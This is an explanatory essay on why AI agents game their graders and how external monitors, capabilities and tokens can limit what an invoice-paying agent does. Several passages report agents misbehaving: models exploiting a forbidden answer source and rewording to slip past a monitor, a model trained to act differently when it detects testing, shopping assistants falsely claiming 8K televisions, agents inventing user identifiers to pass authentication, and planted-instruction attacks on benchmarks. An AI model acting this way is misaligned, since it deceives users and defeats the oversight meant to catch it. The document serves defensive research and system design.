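*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the cause. The researchers trained small models to answer questions and scored only the final answers, while leaving a forbidden source of correct answers within reach. After training, the models used it in nearly every run. Adding a fixed monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour often helped only until the models found wording that got past it. The researchers then trained the monitor alongside the agent, let it read the whole run, and had a separate verifier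 check its accusations against the record. Use of the forbidden source fell to almost zero. Their proof that this works assumes that the verifier's errors are small enough for a correct finding always to score better than a false one, and that the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by cheating. The proof also assumes that the evidence is in the record of the run. A transcript would show whether Ava's agent phoned the supplier, but it would show whether her limit had gone up only if the agent had checked.

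### Differences that no test brings out

A grader who sees everything in a run still sees only the runs that take place. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioural tests cannot distinguish two models under three assumptions:

- The test covers a finite set of situations.
- Models can act on clues that are correlated with being tested.
- Two models exist that behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

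The first assumption holds for any real test. The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. That assumption is plausible for large models, which can represent many different behaviours, but the theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces a model that is safe only when tested.

To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. The model did so on every new request when the announcement kept its original wording. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and in many of the others it gave no valid label. The experiment therefore supports the second assumption for a fixed phrase, but is weak evidence that models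 can recognise tests in general. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to switch labels, the experiment also doesn't show that models would learn to do so without such training.

A simulation illustrates how large a difference could go unseen in testing. Agents crossed a grid containing deadly lava, and every test layout had guardrails. In these tests, a cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that took shortcuts when guardrails were scarce failed 0.008% of the time. When guardrails were present only half the time, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent failed 48.4% of the time.

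This also limits the use of grades as training labels. Suppose all the practice invoices come from made-up suppliers. An agent that verifies new accounts only for those suppliers earns the same grades as one that always verifies them, so training on the grades cannot favour the safer agent, however many invoices of the same kind are added. Santos-Grueiro also shows that the total variation distance between a model's behaviour in tests and in use is at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information that its input carries about which setting it is in. Reducing *I* might therefore help. The firm can do this by using real past invoices for practice, although a model may still misjudge whether its surroundings are real. Examining a model's internal activity might also reveal a difference, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can do this reliably.

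### Could the grader have known?

Before training on grades, developers can check, for each rule, whether the grader could have known the deciding fact, either at the time or from records opened later. Delaying the grade can change it a great deal. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. When customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of their purchases to them fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers first saw a simulated outcome of their purchase, satisfaction and actual value rose together. The method suits facts that a simulation can supply, such as a product's features, but it cannot reveal who wrote the notice in Ava's inbox.

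For Ava's agent, the firm could look for the following records.

| Deciding fact | What a grader could check later | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Ava could approve the payment | The history of her limit in the firm's records | Permission that the director gave aloud |
| Whether the supplier wrote the notice | The supplier's answer when someone phones a known number | The author, if the supplier cannot be reached |
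| Who asked for the account numbers, and why | Login records | Whether Ava meant to sell them |
| Whether the firm could recover the money | Bank statements some weeks later | What would have happened to payments the agent refused |

The agent must not control these records. In the CUDA example, someone who opened the log a month later would learn nothing new, because the agent had already discarded the error. A bank statement is better evidence that a payment went through than the agent's note.

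Good records let graders correct their grades, but they give the model no more information when it acts. Training on the corrected grades can teach the agent to phone before paying, but not to recognise a false notice that reads exactly like a genuine one. Where no record will ever settle the fact, as with Ava's reasons for wanting the account numbers, graders can only guess, and training teaches the agent to reproduce their guesses.

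## What a check outside the model can enforce

When neither the model nor its graders receive the deciding fact, a firm can give the decision to ordinary software. This helps only if the software receives the fact and can stop the action in time.

A guardrail is a program that reads an agent's text and decides whether to allow its next action. Many guardrails never receive the deciding fact. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows that such a guardrail, like a model, fails when it cannot tell situations apart. A filter that reads only Ava's request and the supplier's email cannot tell whether the director raised her limit, but a payment program that looks up the limit can.

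Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that no combination of guardrails can beat the limit set by the information they share. Ray also showed AI judges 123 tool calls twice in identical words, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When Ray also told the judges where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorized version as riskier in about 97% of pairs (counting ties as half), but a model with 3 billion mostly failed to use this information and managed only 56%.

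### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the reference monitor for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. The danger was that a user with a legitimate account could write a malicious program. The monitor therefore checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

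Anderson's report requires that the monitor always run, a property security engineers call *complete mediation*. Any program that can bypass the monitor becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standards. For Ava's firm, the payment program must be the agent's only route to the bank. If the agent can find the bank password in an old email and log in through a browser, the payment program protects very little.

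The monitor must also be tamper-proof. An agent that can edit the supplier register, for example, can get any payment through without altering the payment program.

Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it always works. Hiring experts to attack it is no substitute. Anderson points out that if such a team fails to break in, the security of the system is simply unknown. (No team he knew of had failed.)

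GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, met none of the three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse fully, and several teams had broken into it.

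Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users attach *hooks*, small programs that run at set points. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a "PreToolUse" hook runs before a tool call and can block it. One example hook blocks a command that deletes a folder and its contents, but it runs only if the command matches a filter. A script that deleted the same folder by other means would not match, so the call would go on to the ordinary permission checks. Administrators can install hooks that settings elsewhere cannot disable. This helps against tampering, but the hook still won't run on commands that don't match its filter.

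*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a monitor around the virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the agent runs. A tool call and a script written by the agent reach the monitor as the same file and network operations, so the agent cannot avoid the check by choosing a different method. But the monitor receives file paths and network destinations without the tool's name or the meaning of each value. A rule such as "do not change a supplier's bank details" is easier to write for a tool named for that action than for a stream of network requests. Hempel and colleagues consider the two positions complementary.

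### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Even a monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch one run of a program and halt it just before a forbidden step. Schneider proves that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that something bad must never happen.

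More exactly, let *P* be the set of runs that the rule accepts. *P* is a safety property if every run outside it reaches a step, after finitely many, from which no continuation can bring it back into *P*. In the proof, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never acts at all. It also cannot allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the run might stop at any moment. So if the monitor rejects the beginning of a run, every continuation of that beginning must also fall outside *P*.

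Schneider writes such rules as automata, which are machines with states and instructions for moving between them. A rule against sending messages after reading a secret file needs only two states.

| Current state | Agent reads the secret file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not read the file | Allow, and move to "has read the file" | Allow | Allow |
| Has read the file | Allow | Halt | Allow |

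A check without memory could not apply this rule, because the same email is acceptable before the agent opens the file and forbidden afterwards. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a similar monitor, which can withdraw some of a current agent's tools after the agent reads untrusted text. Ava's firm could use one to withdraw the tool for editing bank details as soon as the agent opens an email from outside the firm.

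A monitor's memory also helps prevent harm that an agent causes through a series of ordinary steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, STAC, in which attacks made of individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. A monitor that keeps a running total can stop an agent from getting around a transfer cap by splitting one invoice into smaller payments. One of Ray's example rules limits the total sent to each recipient per day. This rule needs a trusted clock, because anyone who can change the date can reset the total.

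The two-state automaton can catch only what its definition of "sends a message" covers. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition must include them all. An agent could send a secret by email, in a calendar invitation, or inside the address of a web page it requests.

### Promises and leaks

A rule that something good must eventually happen is not a safety property. Suppose the firm requires the agent to eventually pay every valid invoice. However long the agent has delayed, it could still pay tomorrow, so the monitor can never be certain that the rule has been broken. Halting the agent would not get the invoice paid. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller might do other than deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver it.

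A monitor that watches one run also cannot enforce rules about information flow, but for a different reason. Whether a run leaks a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, which the monitor does not see. Suppose a confidential file records whether the firm is short of cash, and the agent promises a supplier payment on either Friday or Monday. If each day is equally likely whatever the file contains, the promise reveals nothing. If the agent promises Monday only when cash is short, a supplier who knows this and is promised Monday learns that cash is short. A run in which cash is short and the agent promises Monday can occur in both cases, with exactly the same steps, so the monitor cannot tell which case it is watching.

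Monitors can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule in place of the real one. For example, the ban on sending after reading prevents the agent from leaking the file in later messages, but it also blocks every harmless message the agent might send afterwards. Labels on data allow narrower substitutes. A stricter safety rule never lets through anything the original forbids, but the strictest possible rule forbids everything, so a firm has to weigh the harmless actions it would lose.

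### Monitors that can hold an action back

Halting is a crude response. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf, which they model as *edit automata*. Such a monitor can report to the program that an action has succeeded while holding it back, then carry it out once the rest of the sequence proves acceptable. Database transactions work in much the same way, since either all the changes in a transaction take effect or none do.

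This extends enforcement to *renewal properties*. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable. The monitor releases the actions it is holding each time the run reaches an acceptable point, so an acceptable run eventually gets through in full, while an unacceptable one gets no further than its last acceptable point. For example, Ava's firm might require a ledger entry for every transfer. The monitor holds the transfer until the agent makes the entry, then releases both. It still can't force the agent to make the entry, but it blocks the transfer until the agent does.

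A check outside the model still cannot enforce some rules. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program that must eventually close everything it opens. If it always opens a new file before closing the last one, it may eventually close every file even though at least one is always open. A monitor that holds back the program's actions and preserves their order would never have a safe moment to release them.

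Holding an action also fails when the program needs a real response to it. A monitor can't hold an email until it sees the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Ray applies this to agents whose tool calls take effect at once. He proves that a check which must allow, block or replace each call before it runs can enforce only safety properties. Such a check cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot reverse a payment if no confirmation comes, and blocking all payments would also stop the ones that would have been confirmed.

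Hempel and colleagues built a monitor that holds back the effects of an agent's actions where it can. It applies file changes to a copy that only the agent sees. If a network request would return only a report of success, the monitor delays the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the actual answer, the monitor must approve or block the request before it is sent. Fixed rules release most actions, and a separate language model decides whether to release the doubtful ones.

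On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with attackers' instructions planted in the data, the monitor cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent still completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack. A strict version that refused every doubtful action stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of tasks. These results support holding actions over refusing them outright, but they are weaker evidence about the protective boundary itself, because the benchmark's tools are simulated and the researchers had to connect the monitor to them directly. Holding actions also lowered success on longer jobs. In a second benchmark, open-ended tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%.

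### Events that a monitor can only observe

Schneider noticed that a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties because it cannot stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes this by distinguishing *controllable* events, which a monitor can prevent, from *only-observable* events, which it can detect but not prevent.

A monitor can enforce some safety properties but not others. Suppose one rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or make time pass faster, but it can enforce the rule by refusing the login. Suppose another rule requires a delivery within three time units of a request. The monitor cannot enforce this rule, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes without a delivery, and the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

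Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must occur at a controllable event, a program must be able to determine whether the steps so far comply, and a run with no steps yet must comply.

An agent's request for a tool call is usually controllable, but the result often is not. Claude Code's "PostToolUse" hook runs after a call succeeds, when, in the words of an older version of Anthropic's documentation, the "tool already ran", so it can report a bad transfer but not prevent it. The table sorts some events for Ava's agent, assuming that all its transfers go through the payment program.

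| Event | Can the firm's monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a transfer | Yes, before the request reaches the bank |
| The agent opens an email | Yes, if the mail tool asks the monitor first |
| A false notice arrives in the inbox | No, but the monitor can keep it from the agent |
| The director lowers Ava's limit | No, but the monitor can apply the new limit to later transfers |
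| The bank completes a transfer | No |
| An invoice becomes overdue | No |

A firm can often rewrite a rule so that any violation would be an event the firm controls. The payment program cannot enforce "Ava's limit must never fall below the amount of a pending payment", because the director sets the limit. It can enforce "Never send a payment above Ava's current limit". When a rule can't be rewritten this way, as with due dates, the monitor can at least warn a person a few days ahead.

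### What can still go wrong

A check that works perfectly can still permit a harmful action. The invoice may be within Ava's limit and the account may match the register, even though the packaging never arrived. Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement (no action gets around the monitor) from authorization (the monitor releases only the right actions). They guarantee confinement under stated assumptions, even if the agent is malicious, but they can only measure how well authorization works. When attackers could repeatedly rewrite their instructions after failures, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the model that judged doubtful actions mistook the attacker's text for the user's wishes.

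An agent may also supply the facts that the check relies on. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes when a monitor blocked the direct one. If Ava's payment program let the agent fill in the approver's name, the agent could enter the director's. The program should take the approval from the firm's records instead.

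A check written in ordinary code is still unreliable if it depends on an unreliable learned judgment. Code can refuse every email that a classifier flags for containing personal data, but it lets through any that the classifier misses. Ray added a short note about an administrator's prior approval to the text that 11 AI judges received, leaving the harmful instructions unchanged. The share of harmful instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges.

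Someone also has to write the rules, and the rules can be wrong. Ray shows that if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down, no general procedure can determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A simpler language avoids this problem and still covers spending caps and revoked access. Analyzing rules written in that language can reveal a rule that never applies, but it can't reveal that the firm should have set Ava's limit at $10,000 instead of $25,000.

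*Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core has computer-checked proofs. The core ensures that a required approval exists and that the agent uses it up, but even with these proofs, it depends on the reviewer having judged correctly.

The agent can influence the rules without having permission to change them. In the design in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), the agent drafts a policy that takes effect only if a person approves it, and the agent cannot forge that approval. For example, if the agent proposes adding a fraudster's account number to the supplier register and a clerk accepts the update without phoning anyone to check, the number would be trusted as part of the firm's own records.

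### A checklist for the payment program

Before relying on a check outside the model, a firm can work through the following questions.

| Question | Answer for Ava's payment program |
|---|---|
| What does the check see? | The amount, the account number, the supplier register and Ava's current limit, but not whether the goods arrived |
| What can it block? | A transfer that has not yet reached the bank, but not a completed transfer or a missed due date |
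| Who can change its inputs? | The director, who sets limits, and the clerks who edit the register, along with anyone who can mislead them |
| What does it assume? | That the agent has no other route to the bank, that the firm has correctly identified the people who log in, that the hardware works, and that the rule is the right one |

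## Authorization: giving an agent only the authority its task needs

A payment program that checks every transfer against Ava's limit keeps the agent within Ava's authority, but that authority is much wider than this week's invoices require. Ava may have the right to pay any supplier on any day and to edit suppliers' bank details. An agent that works under her login has those rights too, even while it summarizes a newsletter. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*, meaning permission a program holds because of its identity, whatever task it is doing. A firm can instead give the agent a separate, narrower permission for each task. The case for doing so is older than language models, and its best-known example is a program that destroyed a company's billing records.

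### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in SYSX on which language features people used, so staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory.

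The billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler asked to write there, the operating system found that it had the licence and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The compiler had been given the right to write to that file for a different purpose, and it used that right on behalf of a user who didn't have it. Hardy calls a program a *confused deputy* when someone leads it to use its own authority for a person who lacks that authority.

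Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but a person with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare then let programs state whether they were acting under their own authority or their user's. Some programs needed more than two authorities, and the scheme was hard to extend beyond files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

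The operating system correctly applied its rules to the request, as a reference monitor should. But the request would have been the same whether the compiler was acting for itself or for the user, so the operating system could not determine whose authority should count. A bank has the same problem when an agent uses Ava's login, because the transfer request looks the same whether Ava wanted the payment or a stranger's email prompted it.

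### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy's solution is the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to the billing file couldn't hand over a capability for it. The compiler wouldn't have to work out whose authority applies to each write, because the capability for the file carries that authority.

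Most systems instead use *access-control lists*, which record for each resource who may use it and how. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares the two using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access-control list is one column, stored with the resource, and a program's capabilities are one row, stored with the program. The two differ, although they seem to hold the same information, because under a list the program must refer to the resource by a name, which anyone can type, and the system checks permission separately. The compiler went wrong because the name and the permission were separate.

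| | Access-control list | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| How a program refers to a resource | By a name that carries no permission | By the capability itself |
| What a new task requires | A new entry, which someone must later remove | A new capability, which can expire |
| What an auditor can easily see | Everyone who can use the bank account | Everything one agent can use |

Lists also need stable names for the users they cover, so administrators usually list user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated each running program as a separate user. Listing accounts suits employees better than agents, because an agent may start a new task every few minutes, and a single entry for "the invoice agent" has to grant every permission that any of its tasks might need.

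Hardy reports that capabilities usually made systems smaller, rather than larger as he had feared, because they replaced so many special-purpose checks. However, he worked for a company that had built an operating system based on capabilities.

### Passing authority on and taking it back

The holder of a capability can *delegate* it (pass it to another program) and can *attenuate* it first (make a weaker version). For example, an agent with permission to pay 12 suppliers could give a helper program permission to pay only one of them.

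Miller and colleagues argue that the spread of capabilities can be controlled and that capabilities can be revoked, both of which critics had long denied, in systems where programs can send messages only along capabilities. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has capabilities for both, so a firm can keep authority away from Bob by giving no one a capability for Bob. To make Bob's access revocable, Alice gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages to Carol, and keeps the switch that turns it off. Once she turns it off, neither Bob's capability nor any copy he gave to Ted reaches Carol.

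A capability sent between computers is usually a string of digits that cryptography protects from forgery. *Macaroons* are capabilities to which any holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove. The issuer uses a secret key *k* to compute a message authentication code for the token, *t*₀ = MAC(*k*, token). To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "only until Friday", the holder computes *t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, *c*₁) and passes on *t*₁ without *t*₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way but cannot undo the first, because that would require *t*₀. The issuer has *k*, so it can check the chain by recomputing it.

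*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an agent delegates a task without passing on the limits of its authority. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without telling it that the user authorized only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the bank pays. A read-only token sent with the request would have stopped the payment, provided the finance agent had no standing authority of its own. If it also had the firm's bank password, it would be another confused deputy, able to use that password for a payment the user never authorized.

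An expiry time limits the harm if nobody revokes a token, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may outlast its task or expire halfway through. They suggest also limiting the number of uses and tying the token to the state of the work, so that a token for paying invoices, for example, expires when the last one is paid.

### A token for this week's invoices

Suppose Ava may approve payments up to $10,000, and on Wednesday she asks the agent to pay the week's invoices. Before the agent opens any email, the firm's software uses its own records to issue a token. The token permits payments to the 12 suppliers with invoices due, at the account numbers in the supplier register, up to $10,000 each and $30,000 in total, until 5 p.m. on Friday. The payment program checks each transfer against the token and keeps a running total.

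| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay the cleaning company's $4,000 invoice | Goes through |
| Pay the packaging supplier's $18,400 invoice | Blocked, because it exceeds $10,000 |
| Pay $6,000 to the new account in the emailed notice | Blocked, because the account is not in the register |
| Change the packaging supplier's bank details | Blocked, because the token covers only payments |
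| Pay a listed supplier the following Monday | Blocked, because the token has expired |
| Pay a listed supplier $9,000 for goods that never arrived | Goes through |
| Pay the $4,000 invoice twice, or split the $18,400 one in two | Goes through, unless the token also lists invoice numbers and amounts |

To pay the $18,400, the finance director can issue a second token for that one payment. Ava cannot issue this token because nobody can delegate authority they don't have.

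The agent is as likely to misjudge an invoice as before, but the token caps the loss at $30,000. As long as the supplier register is correct, the money can go only to companies that the firm already deals with and could ask for a refund.

The firm should also keep the token out of the model's context. Anyone with a copy of a simple token can use it, and an agent that can read its token can be talked into emailing it to someone. The harness can hold the token and attach it to each payment request.

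### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities prevent some confused-deputy attacks but not all. In its model, an attacker and a trusted program run in turn and share memory. The program is free of such attacks if, for every item the attacker wants to change, either the item ends up the same whatever the attacker does, or the attacker could have written the final value without the program's help.

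Capabilities stop attacks like the one on Tymshare, in which the attacker tells the program where to write, but not attacks in which the attacker influences how the program uses a capability it already holds.

| What the attacker controls | Example for Ava's agent | Do capabilities stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which item the program writes to | An email asks the agent to save an attachment over the supplier register | Yes, if the agent can write only through a capability that the sender supplies |
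| The value the program writes | A supplier's invoice overstates the amount due | No |
| A choice the program makes | A false delivery note persuades the agent to pay | No |

A further theorem gives conditions under which capabilities do stop every attack. Leaving aside steps that the programmer has deliberately exempted, neither the trusted program's code nor the memory it reads can start with a capability for any item that the attacker wants to change but cannot change directly. Rajani and colleagues call these restrictions "extremely strong", and they would leave Ava's agent unable to pay anyone.

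The exemption exists because some outside influence is legitimate. A compiler that charges by program size has to let the user's file affect the bill. An agent that pays invoices has to let suppliers' invoices affect what it pays, so someone must decide how far that influence may go. The $10,000 and $30,000 limits are one such decision. Rajani and colleagues also prove that tracking everything that influenced each value and choice prevents all the attacks in their model, without needing the restrictions on what the program holds. This is one reason to attach labels to data.

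### Checking each tool call against the task

Several agent systems from 2026 apply these ideas at a *policy enforcement point*, a reference monitor for tool calls. Surapani and colleagues find that many deployments don't meet this standard because they approve a broad tool before work starts, hide some tools but leave the rest unrestricted, or only log calls after they run. A check in the agent's harness can use information about the task but misses calls that bypass the harness, while a check at the accounting server covers every caller but needs reliable information about what Ava asked for.

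A person can supply that information by signing the instructions. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026), an employee prepares a list of templates before the agent starts. Each template names a tool, fixes some of its inputs and limits the others, for example to a list of approved payees. Software adds to each template a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The employee signs only the hash of the first template and the length of the list, which protects every template and their order. While the agent works, a checker releases one template at a time and refuses any tool call that does not fit it.

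The checker was tested on 85 cases in which planted text was meant to change the details of a legitimate financial action, such as turning an $85 payment to a utility into a $500 payment to someone else. Without the checker, the attack succeeded in 51.8% of cases with DeepSeek-Chat, 100% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.4% with GPT-5 Reasoning, though the last figure is low mostly because that model rarely produced a usable tool call. With the checker, no altered call went through. On the simulated office tasks of AgentDojo, the checker cut the attack success rate to zero for three of four models and from 44.4% to 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In all the remaining cases, the agent had merely mentioned a hotel that the attacker wanted it to recommend, which the checker didn't prevent because it controls tool calls and not what the agent writes.

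With the protection in place, the completion score on 30 longer workplace tasks with no attack fell from 49.0% to 40.5%. The approach also requires someone to know the important details in advance. If an employee has already read every invoice and signed the payee and amount, the agent has little left to decide. Weng and colleagues say that ordinary workflow software is enough when inputs are fully structured. They intend their system for work where the agent has to interpret messy documents but should not choose the payee.

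In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) give each risky tool a set of required facts, *α*. The agent can call the tool only when *α* is a subset of *s*, the facts the system has established so far. For example, the tool for transferring funds requires the fact "payment confirmed", which only a separate confirmation tool can set. Tools that copy text from emails or web pages can never set such a fact.

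Iyer and Babu compared these locks with a filter that shows the agent whatever tool is useful for its next step. Across seven models, planted instructions triggered a dangerous call in 25% of trials with the filter and in none with the locks. The 25% follows from the test's design, which put a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks, so it is a poor guide to how often this would happen at a real firm. In a separate test with a simulated agent that obeyed every planted instruction, the rate with locks rose to 25% when attackers could forge the facts the locks required.

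The locks also don't check how an agent uses a tool once it is unlocked. If Ava confirms a payment to the cleaning company and the system records only "payment confirmed", the agent could use the unlocked tool to pay someone else. The confirmation should specify the payee, the account and the amount, as a capability would.

### When a trusted signer passes on hostile text

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, August 2026, corrected in October) tested signatures and tokens together on agents that managed files and could delete them. Attackers planted false records, such as a notice that the agent now had permission to delete everything. One defence added a message authentication code to every legitimate record and discarded any record without a valid code before the model could read it. The other refused any deletion that lacked a valid token.

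With both defences on, Leong tested four models against three routes of attack, running 150 trials of each combination. None of the 1,800 trials ended in a forbidden deletion, though zero in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5% for each combination, at 95% confidence. Legitimate deletions still went through in at least 149 of 150 trials for every model. The absence of forbidden deletions mostly confirms that the code worked as designed, since a false record never reached the model and a deletion without a token could not run. It does not estimate how well the system would withstand attackers who study it and adapt.

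The defences did worse when a trusted component signed hostile text. A program that saves incoming documents, for example, may sign whatever arrives, including an attacker's instructions. The valid signature shows who vouched for the record, but not whether the record's author had the right to order a deletion. The models tried to carry out the signed instructions in 62% to 100% of trials. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, the second defence blocked every attempt because the program that signed the record could not issue tokens. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, the attackers had asked for an action that the token check did not cover, and the request reached the tool in 38% and 100% of trials, respectively.

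In October, Leong added a test on real files, with tokens that allowed deletion only within one folder. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder, and the check stopped every attempt. When the hostile text contained instructions to delete files inside the folder, the models deleted them in 31 of 42 trials. Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities cannot prevent this kind of attack, because the agent already has the authority and the attacker only has to influence how the agent uses it.

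Of the 83 attempts, 34 used a link inside the folder that pointed outside it. The check that followed the link refused all 34, which a check that read only the text of the file path would have allowed. Hardy's objection to names also applies here, because the model supplied a name and the software had to work out what it referred to.

### How agents get their authority in practice

Most agents that act on someone's account use OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize one program to use another service without giving that program their password. The person approves the program's request at an authorization server, which issues a token listing *scopes*, or broad permissions such as reading files.

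The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools that builds on OAuth. Its revision of July 28, 2026 requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, the current draft of OAuth. MCP's security rules also require an agent's software to name the tool server it wants a token for, and require servers to check the tokens they receive. If a malicious calendar service tries the agent's calendar token on the accounting system, the accounting system should refuse it because the token names a different server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, writes that the revision turned lessons from this kind of mix-up and from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements.

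These rules help establish that a request comes from software that Ava authorized to use the accounting system, but not that she wanted this payment. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary scope leaves out the task's purpose, the permitted recipients, the number of uses and when the task is complete. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add details of a particular transaction, which would bring an OAuth token closer to the one in the invoice example. The permission systems that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds can restrict an agent to certain tools or roles, but the agent's credential also doesn't record which user's task justifies a call.

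An agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in as Ava, the bank's records cannot show which of them made a payment, and the firm cannot shut the agent out without shutting Ava out too. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments by April 2 on how to identify agents, authorize them and keep reliable records of what they do. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions plans for a demonstration project. In a later post, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

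The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, has not yet produced a finished guideline from its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), and the project page still invites comments. A firm that deploys an agent now can follow MCP's rules for issuing and checking tokens, but it has to decide for itself what each token should permit.

### What if nobody can list what a task needs?

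Ava might ask the agent to "sort out our overdue accounts" rather than to pay a known set of invoices. The agent may have to search old contracts, write to suppliers, correct an entry or make a payment, and nobody can say beforehand which. A narrow token would prevent it from finishing the task, while one broad enough for every possibility would do little to protect the firm. Weng and colleagues accept that their own system has this limit and exclude open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, from its scope. Surapani and colleagues consider turning a request in ordinary language into an enforceable permission an unsolved problem.

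But capabilities don't require a complete list in advance. Nobody at Tymshare could have listed every file users would want for their debugging output, but under Hardy's scheme each user supplies the capability along with the request. An agent can likewise start with little authority and ask for more as the work requires. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) discusses this for long tasks, where new information creates a need for new privileges. The protocol's term for the extra request is step-up authorization. The extra authority must come from someone entitled to give it, not from an email the agent has just read.

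Firms could also have a model write the permissions for each task, as a system called Progent does. Weng and colleagues compared Progent with their own system. When GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat wrote Progent's rules, some were too loose to stop planted instructions. When Kimi 2.6, a more capable model, wrote them, no attack got through. Having the model write the rules from Ava's request alone, before it sees any emails, is safer, but this is still a learned check, and the model can misunderstand what she wanted.

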